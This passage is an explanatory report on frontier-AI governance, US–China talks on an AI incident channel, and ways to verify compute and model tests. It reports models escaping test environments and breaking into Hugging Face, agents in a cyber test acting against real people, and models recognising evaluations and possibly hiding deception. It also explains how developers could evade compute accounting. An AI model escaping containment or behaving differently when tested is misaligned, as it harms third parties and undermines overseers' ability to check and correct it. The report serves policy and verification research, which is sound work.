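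The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, produced a declaration that more than eighty countries endorsed, including the United States and China. It dealt largely with spreading the benefits of AI and relied on voluntary initiatives. Several companies separately promised to share anonymised statistics on how people use their models and to test the models in more languages. This information is useful, but a rival government would learn very little from it about a dangerous model. Of the four summits, only Bletchley and New Delhi produced declarations that both Washington and Beijing accepted, and neither declaration required either government to do anything the other could check.

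### Two agreements in the autumn of 2026

The next round of pledges followed a series of accidents. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models had reached outside their test environments, in some cases into other organisations' computer systems. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

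The accord calls for four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether they hack systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. The outside auditor is new for many companies, but each company appoints its own auditor, and the reports go to its own directors.

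Nobody can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as telling the companies to police themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed but told reporters it was only "a start". *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that the leading laboratories already had many of these controls. One of OpenAI's models had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web and then broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Having a control did not prevent the break-in, which is a good argument for the outside auditor.

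President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the second agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six states and ten companies, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and adding the Japanese company Sakana AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

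The Paris Call is more specific than the summit declarations. Its signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, so that others can compare them, and to create a shared public repository. Developers promised to build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This goes beyond the usual concern with public release, which matters because the accidents of 2026 happened largely in testing. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

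The wording is weaker where it deals with the involvement of outsiders. Developers will support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and again "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". On serious incidents, the signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They set no deadline for a warning and no size of incident that would trigger one. The French safety group CeSIA said that the Call lacked teeth, and Stanciuc notes the absence of shared risk limits. The Soviet notice of Zapad-81 left out items on a list of required contents, but a company that sent no warning at all could plausibly say that it had kept to the Paris text.

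Later in November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on all countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks. Such a framework would include the two states missing from Paris, but Guterres was asking countries to negotiate one, and there was no text yet to sign.

### Scoring the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored sixteen companies on eight promises they had made to the American government, beginning in July 2023. The study broke each promise into detailed criteria and gave credit for conduct that companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Companies averaged 17% for this, and eleven of the sixteen scored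 zero.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence. The company may still guard its weights well, and it has a decent reason not to publish details that could help a thief. Without those details, however, outsiders cannot tell good security from none. The promise on weights thus raises, on a smaller scale, the problem Coe and Vaynman found in arms control, where evidence that would reassure one party may expose the other.

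Stelling and colleagues' *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that companies had only partly carried out the Seoul commitments. Twelve companies had published a framework, fewer than the sixteen that signed in Seoul, and others had joined the pledge since. The researchers scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Most of the frameworks did not specify a level of capability at which the company would pause development, although the main Seoul promise was to stop if the risks became too great.

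These percentages depend on the researchers' criteria, which are stricter than anything the companies had agreed to. The study also measured only what companies wrote down, and a company with a brief document might behave more carefully than one with a detailed document. Still, an outsider cannot show that a company has crossed a limit it never stated.

### Anthropic and the promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, went further than most companies' pledges. It committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' capabilities. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped this unilateral commitment. Anthropic instead promised to publish regular reports on risk, and made a weaker promise to delay development if its leaders judged both that the company was ahead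 of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. On this view, if one careful developer pauses, less careful ones take the lead and the world may be in more danger. Amodei (2026) makes the same case against a general pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

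Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read a draft of the new policy and found the change understandable but worrying. Without a fixed threshold, the danger can rise a little with each model and never reach a point where somebody has to stop.

Kaplan's argument is a strong reason not to expect a single company to hold back for long. It also shows that the original pledge guaranteed little, because Anthropic could rewrite it when it became burdensome. Under the Stockholm rules, a government that stopped announcing its exercises could expect others to stop announcing theirs. Anthropic risked no such loss, because its competitors had offered nothing in return for its restraint.

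The remaining promise depends on Anthropic's own view of the race. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning by September. Amodei called for a slower pace that month, but for the whole industry.

### Pledges that became law

Three jurisdictions have turned parts of these pledges into legal duties. Each uses a threshold based on training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

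| | Threshold | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, with the main duties for companies earning over $500 million a year | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
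| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, much as they promised in Seoul, and lets the state fine them for breaking it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services incident reports and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models that they use only internally. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in 2027.

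The European law gives officials more power to inspect models themselves. Developers of the most capable models have had to assess risks and report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. If a company's documents are not enough to show whether it is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access through the model's programming interface or to its source code. It can then order the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

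The American federal government has been more hesitant. In 2026 Trump signed an executive order on government review of powerful models before release. A May draft allowed 90 days for the review, and the signed order cut this to 30, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). A consultant quoted in the article says Trump delayed signing the stricter version after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised him on AI.

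### Regulators and foreign inspectors

A European official evaluating a model and a Swedish officer inspecting a Soviet exercise would both be checking someone else's account, but the official has far more power. The Commission can fine a company and take its product off the market, and the company can challenge this only in court. The Swedish officer could only write a report, and Sweden could not impose a penalty.

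The company also risks less by giving regulators access. It may fear leaks to competitors, but the law requires officials to protect its trade secrets, and its own government is not planning for a war against it. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the safe maximum of access is much higher for domestic regulators than for a foreign state. Regulators can therefore demand things, such as source code, that the United States would be very unlikely to show Chinese inspectors.

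Domestic rules do little to reassure a rival country. California keeps companies' incident reports out of its public-records system, so Chinese officials do not see them. If an American regulator announced that a laboratory was complying, China would have to trust the regulator's competence and honesty at a time when the American government openly wants its companies to win. American officials would have the same doubts about assurances from Chinese regulators. A legislature can also repeal the rules without consulting anyone abroad.

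The EU is a partial exception, because most of the frontier companies it regulates are American. It has power over them because they want to sell in Europe. The Commission has no authority over the American government, and the AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which are the systems a rival would most want to know about.

Domestic law could still make an international agreement easier to carry out. A government that already requires companies to record training runs and report incidents would have information to share, while one that relied on voluntary pledges would first have to ask the companies for it.

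### Evaluators inside the laboratory

The most ambitious proposal for domestic oversight in 2026 came from Amodei (2026), who heads a company it would regulate. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on risk could keep up. He proposed three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a laboratory with access similar to an employee's. Democratic governments and the industry would together govern the pace of development. The United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

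Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, and the evaluators had started work by the end of November. Someone who is there every day can notice things that a company would leave out of a report, much as the American monitors at Votkinsk could see what left the factory between visits. But those monitors were there under a treaty, while Anthropic's evaluators are there at the company's invitation, which makes them closer to observers than to inspectors in the CSCE's vocabulary.

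On 30 November Amodei outlined a law that would remove this discretion. Its five principles are mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and government authority over the pace of the frontier. The government could block training it judged too risky. After building a much stronger model, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next one. Amodei also described voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards these rules.

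The proposal had little support in Washington. In September, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) had already reported that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027 and may be more receptive, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), but a bill would still have to get past a sceptical White House. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

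Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry, or its leading firm, shapes the rules to suit itself. In September he had told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" and that safety was up to the developers (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, CBS News, 2026). *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) sets out Sacks's related argument that companies worried about the pace can slow down without the government's permission. Karpf distrusts Amodei for nearly the opposite reason. He wants regulation but doubts that the industry should design it.

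The charge has some merit. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a large company can afford auditors and resident evaluators more easily than a small one. Since Anthropic already has evaluators in place, a law requiring them would cost its competitors more. A speed limit is harder to judge. One that applied equally to everyone would tend to preserve the leader's advantage, but one that applied only to the most capable models would hold back the leader while others caught up. The effect would depend on the thresholds, and Amodei called his essay an early outline.

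A self-interested proposal can still be good. Any company may slow down without permission, but Anthropic decided in February that it could no longer promise to do so alone, and that decision is the reply to Sacks.

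## United States–China talks and the AI incident channel, 2024–2026

The American and Chinese governments have a larger version of Anthropic's problem, since neither wants to hold its developers back while the other country's race ahead. Their officials have discussed AI on and off since 2024. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a line for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, which each government's summit statement covered in one sentence. The agreement is the closest the two countries have come to the notices that European armies began sending in 1975.

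### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai trace the talks to November 2023, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in San Francisco and agreed that their governments should discuss AI. Officials held the first talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

The two delegations differed in membership and aims, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with support from science, industry and internet agencies. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and brought specialists in AI safety and critical technologies. The Chinese diplomats treated AI as part of the wider relationship, as they had treated climate talks, while the Americans wanted a technical discussion of risk and misuse.

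A diplomat responsible for relations with the United States can agree to more meetings but is badly placed to decide which AI models are dangerous. The delegations announced no joint statement or shared project. American officials complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The Chinese side also wanted the United Nations to have the central role in making rules for AI, which the American side did not endorse.

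Biden and Xi met for the last time in Lima that November. The White House announced that they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs counts this as the first time the two countries' leaders had formally said so.

The commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear launches was a declaration in the CSCE's terms. Neither government gave up much by making it, since neither had an obvious reason to let a machine launch its missiles. Checking it would mean examining nuclear command systems, which both governments guard more closely than almost anything else. The wording also leaves them free to use AI in the steps before a decision, such as detecting an incoming missile or recommending a target.

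### What brought them back to the table

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and for more than a year his administration showed little interest in a dialogue on AI safety. Officials from the two countries argued mainly about chips. On 19 May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that Trump and Xi had agreed during Trump's visit to Beijing to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had not yet formally announced the talks.

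Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails, but that it was "a little hard to say, 'Let's put on guardrails,'" to a competitor. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would draw up a protocol on best practices so that "non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". In the same interview, he described a sudden jump in capability with Anthropic's model Mythos and predicted similar jumps at OpenAI and Google.

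Keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists is a convenient aim for rivals, because it threatens neither government's own programme. Some specialists still thought the Beijing summit had achieved little. Junmin Wang, a sociologist quoted in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology.

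Agents based on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two months after the Beijing summit. The incident may be why officials who had spoken in May about non-state actors were discussing early warnings by September, though neither government has said so publicly. It happened too late to have influenced the leaders' decision to talk.

Malicious use worried American officials too. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable access to two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China.

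Asia Times (2026) reports that state media and other commentators in China thought the United States wanted AI talks because it feared losing the race. China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. Their explanation is hard to test, but Trump and Bessent both said in May that the United States was well ahead, and a government can want talks about accidents whether or not it is leading.

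### New York and Washington, September 2026

The next talks took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, as part of trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Bessent led the American one with the trade representative, Jamieson Greer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the economic discussions at some length but has only one sentence on AI. Officials discussed sharing information on risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

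The delegation heads were better matched than in Geneva, since both were in charge of economic relations. But neither commands the armed forces, and each would need help from other departments to judge a technical alert. Before the talks, the consultant Paul Triolo told Reuters that he expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, such as the definition of a frontier model. The published results do not include one.

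Xi's state visit to Washington ran from 23 to 25 September. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written on the last day, reported that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line before they met. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet that included the line, and the Chinese government released its own statement the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

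Both statements announce a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, and say that the countries agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government "in November 2026". The word "next" suggests that both counted the New York talks as the first round. China's commerce ministry had called New York the two sides' first dialogue on AI, according to the state broadcaster CCTV, apparently treating the Geneva meeting as part of a different series.

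The governments' accounts even differ on what to call the subject. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, the term Trump prefers. The Chinese statement kept "AI", as did Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). On 29 September Trump signed an executive order replacing "AI" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The difference is harmless in itself, but "super intelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people, and negotiators will need a more exact term than either to decide which models a rule covers.

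ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry also said the countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Neither government has explained which incidents each of the two lines would handle. If an AI-controlled military drone went astray near Taiwan, officials might reasonably use either.

### Four things the texts leave out

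People close to the talks acknowledged that the details were missing. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to CCTV, quoted a person involved on the Chinese side in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November AI dialogue between China and the US will discuss"). The person said that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to work on specific problems in November.

According to the article, officials would first have to agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They would also have to settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it does not report. The article argues that the channel "cannot stop at a verbal agreement". Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggests in the article that his state could try cooperating with China first, because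 the federal government might move slowly.

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the channel on 10 November, at a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that he spoke of rapid warnings about serious incidents and said the dialogue would also cover human oversight and how to assess advanced models before release. Seven weeks after the summit, he still described the channel as a plan. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about incidents involving its own models.

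| | White House text, 25 September | Chinese text, 26 September | Later statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | "SI incidents", undefined | "AI incidents", undefined | Bessent: serious incidents involving a country's own models |
| Who sends and receives an alert | Not stated | Not stated | Nothing published |
| How fast | Not stated | Not stated | Bessent: promptly, with no number of hours or days |
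| What must follow | Not stated | Not stated | Yuyuan Tantian: still to be negotiated |

If the channel had existed in July, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, American officials would first have had to learn of the break-in from the companies. They would then have had to decide, with no help from the published texts, whether a break-in at one company was serious enough to report to China. If so, they would have needed a Chinese office to contact, and that office would have needed instructions on whether to warn Chinese companies, ask questions or simply file the message.

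Bessent's phrase about a country's own models is also hard to apply to models that anyone can download and run, which many Chinese developers publish. If criminals in a third country used one of these in a cyberattack, the incident would involve a Chinese model, but Chinese officials might know less about the attack than the victims. Making the developer's government responsible for the warning works better for models that stay on the developer's own computers.

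The two governments have also not published any commitment to use the line. They agreed to establish it, but a government that stayed silent after an accident would not violate any published commitment.

The channel could still be useful. If an escaped American model attacked a Chinese power company, the attack would look to the company much like the work of American hackers. A quick message that the model was out of control could keep Chinese officials from retaliating and help their engineers stop the attack. But Chinese officials would have to take the Americans' word for it, because the published terms give them no way to check. An intelligence agency that had launched the attack on purpose could send the same message.

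As published, the channel provides for notification after an event. Neither government has promised to give advance notice of a training run, a dangerous test or a new model, as CSCE states did for military manoeuvres. The texts also do not provide for observation or inspection. Some call the channel a "red telephone", and the comparison with the 1963 hotline is fair, because the hotline also let US and Soviet leaders explain themselves without admitting anyone to their bases.

 

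Kelly and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, want the American and Chinese governments to form a "habit of talking" before the first crisis. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make the two countries' stability more durable. But in Cold War Europe, the habit of sending notices did little to persuade Soviet leaders to accept inspectors.

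### Chips, copied models and export controls

The two governments were competing harder over AI while they discussed its risks. On Monday 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said the most advanced chip China could buy, under licence, was still Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while trying to develop their own.

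The September talks also covered intellectual property. American companies have accused Chinese developers of copying their models by collecting large numbers of answers and training new models on them. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in January 2025.

China has also moved to protect its own technology. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies but said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

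These disputes give both governments reasons to keep quiet about accidents. If a Chinese official reported that a model had escaped, the Americans might cite the report when they next tightened the chip rules. Chinese developers would learn something about a model's capabilities from an American alert that explained how it had escaped. Bessent argues that the competition and the safety talks do not interfere with each other, but in the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

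The Trump administration also opposes global rules for AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control the technology centrally. That position is compatible with a line between two governments, but less so with the last item on Yuyuan Tantian's list for November, letting more countries have a say.

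### Shenzhen and the November dialogue

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. According to Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for more cooperation, along with farm products and energy. Xinhua used his term when paraphrasing him and "artificial intelligence" when paraphrasing Xi. Its report did not mention the incident channel.

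The next day Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he said that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. That wording would cover only the decision to begin a large attack, whereas the first would also cover a drone choosing a single target. The Chinese report contains neither version.

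The White House announcement in Lima two years earlier was clearer, though it covered only nuclear weapons. "Involved" is weaker than "in control", since an officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is involved in the decision but may not control it. Without an agreed text, the two armed forces could follow quite different rules and both claim to be keeping the agreement.

It is unclear whether the AI dialogue due in November took place. On 17 November EconoTimes still described it as due. On 24 November a caption to an article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese magazine Caixin gave November as the date for the next dialogue, without mentioning that a session had been held. In September, IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had suggested that the "next exchange" probably meant the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the dialogue happened, but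 the Chinese report of that meeting shows no progress on the problems that Yuyuan Tantian had listed. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

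## What notification, observation and inspection would mean for frontier AI

The AI incident channel would carry only warnings after an accident. Advance notice, observation and inspection could also have equivalents for frontier AI, but AI development is much harder to see than a military exercise. A tank division spreads across open country, whereas a company training a dangerous model may use the same chips and the same kind of building as one answering customers' questions.

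Most researchers working on AI verification concentrate on compute, meaning the chips and the calculations they perform. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains that chips are easier to control and check than data or algorithms because they are physical objects.

### What a government could declare

A government could give notice of its country's AI chips, the data centres that house them, large training runs, safety test results and serious incidents. Each reporting requirement needs a threshold, or officials would have to report every small computer and every minor software fault. The thresholds below are only illustrative.

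| Declaration | Possible threshold | What a rival could check without access |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 10,000 high-end chips under one owner | Sales and production records |
| Data centres | 10 megawatts of power | Satellite images of buildings and cooling equipment |
| Training runs | 10²⁵ FLOP | Very little |
| Test results | Every model above the training threshold | The model's behaviour, if it is on public release |
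| Incidents | Damage to systems outside the developer's control | Whatever the victims notice |

Chips and large data centres are the easiest to check. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need. Analysts recognise such a site by its cooling equipment, which is unusually large for the building. A site with 1,000 chips can use more ordinary air-cooled units, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

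Koopmanschap and Barten also cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It had located the data centres for just 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for large sites. A rival could therefore check a declared national total fairly well but would often not know where the chips were.

An outside analyst may be able to tell that a data centre is drawing a lot of power, but not whether its owner is using that power for a training run. A notice of a training run would be much like the Soviet notice of an exercise in Byelorussia, in that both are one side's own account of what it is doing.

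Proposals for AI treaties differ widely on the scale of computing at which duties should begin. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four would ban training above a set amount of compute, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The strictest would also monitor any group of chips as powerful as 16 H100s. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. They acknowledge that smaller projects may also be dangerous, but checking those could mean intruding on ordinary computers.

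### A training run of 29 days

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so assume that the company gets 40% of the possible output. The total is

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

The company performs about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP a day. It would reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after 29 days and California's threshold of 10²⁶ after more than nine months. The proposed ban with the lowest threshold would stop it after three days, and the one with the highest after nearly eight years.

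With 100,000 chips, the company would reach the EU threshold in under three days. Inspectors who needed 36 hours to enter the country, as under the Stockholm agreement, would miss half of the run. But a computer can keep a detailed record of a training run, whereas troops leave little behind when they go back to barracks, so inspectors who trust the record might not need to be there during the run.

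The company could obscure the total by splitting the run. If it trains for 15 days, stops, and trains for another 14 days elsewhere, each part comes to about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold. The EU rule addresses this by counting all the compute used to train a model, but an official who finds two separate jobs still has to establish that the second continued the first. Soviet inspectors had a similar problem with the American troops at Iron Forge.

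A company can also train a model at several sites at once. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that a government trying to hide a large training run would spread it across sites, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Harack and colleagues deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that developers will lose little efficiency by splitting up a run.

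A simpler way to evade the count is to leave some chips undeclared. If the company declares only 6,000 of its 10,000 chips, its records will show 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP after 29 days, and the inspectors will get the wrong total even if every entry is true.

Inspectors can also work backwards from the threshold. At 40% use, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, or 8% of the roughly 88 million that 10,000 chips have in a year. If the company can prove what its chips were doing for more than 92% of the year, it could not have carried out a secret run of that size. This method, known as compute accounting, gets harder as data centres grow, because with 100,000 chips the secret run would need less than 1% of the year's chip-hours and the records would have to be more than 99% complete. A cautious inspector would also assume that a cheat could get more than 40% out of the chips, and would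 therefore require even more complete records.

### Joint tests and resident evaluators

The closest equivalent to observing an exercise is attending a test of a model. In the simplest arrangement, two governments would each run an agreed set of tests on their own country's models and compare the results. They could then let each other's specialists watch the tests or test the models directly.

Allies already do some of this, though none of the arrangements described here involves a rival state. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) mentions a joint research and testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), tests leading models before and after release, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends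 Report factsheet*. In 2026 AISI agreed to work with Australia on good practice in testing, and Britain and Germany announced a collaboration. On 5 May 2026 the American government's testing centre announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

Tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon would be a poor choice for rivals, because the questions may themselves contain sensitive knowledge about weapons. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that joint safety research could improve a rival's models, or let one side put hidden weaknesses into shared software. They think research on verification methods carries less risk, and cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as a precedent.

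Software may help auditors keep their questions secret. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting co-hosted by the research group FAR.AI, describes work by Koen van der Veen of OpenMined on confidential audits, in which neither the developer nor the auditor has to hand over its model or test, respectively.

The tests themselves can also be dangerous. In one of AISI's cyber tests in 2026, AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people. The institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October the institute had tightened internet controls and begun monitoring tests as they ran, and was able to resume most of the work. Two rival governments would need precautions at least as strict before testing a model together, since an accident could damage systems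 in either country.

Resident evaluators, like those at Anthropic, would stay between tests. They could see models that a company uses internally and has not released, and check its reports against what its staff do. The AViD summary notes that most outside evaluators now have limited resources and a limited view of how companies develop their models. A foreign evaluator in residence would need a narrower role, because a person with an employee's access could learn most of the company's secrets. At Votkinsk, American monitors checked only vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. A foreign evaluator might similarly see the list of training runs and incidents but not the code or the model's weights.

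### Models that recognise a test

Warsaw Pact commanders staged demonstrations for foreign observers. AI developers could do the same, and a model may also behave differently in a test without anyone having instructed it to.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) gave models records of conversations and tasks and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Leading models did much better than chance. On some sets of test records, three of them gave a combined average probability above 83% that a record came from a test.

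AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that in tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

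A model that mentions a possible test may still behave as it would anywhere else. Anthropic tried to measure how test awareness relates to behavior by examining the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during its audits. In 43% of the audit records, a judging model linked signs of test awareness to a specific choice that Mythos made, up from 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. The blogger cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for test awareness.

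According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless in tests and act differently afterwards, and that more capable models will probably hide this better.

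A bad result in a joint test would be more informative than a good one, because a model that breaks into another computer during the test is able to do so, while a model that behaves well may only have recognised that it was being tested. Records of ordinary use are better evidence of how a model normally behaves, and a resident evaluator is more likely to see them than a team that visits for two days.

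### What inspectors could check on site

Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe a simple inspection that governments could begin at once. Inspectors would visit the declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that nobody removes any. They would need permission to enter but no new technology. They would not learn from the count what the chips are calculating.

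Inspectors need records of the jobs that an operator's chips run. The operator can log every job, but it can also write a false log, so the inspectors have to test a sample. During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the unfinished model. Inspectors could pick two successive copies at random, repeat the training between them with the same data and code, and check whether they get the second copy from the first. If the developer had invented the record, the results should not match.

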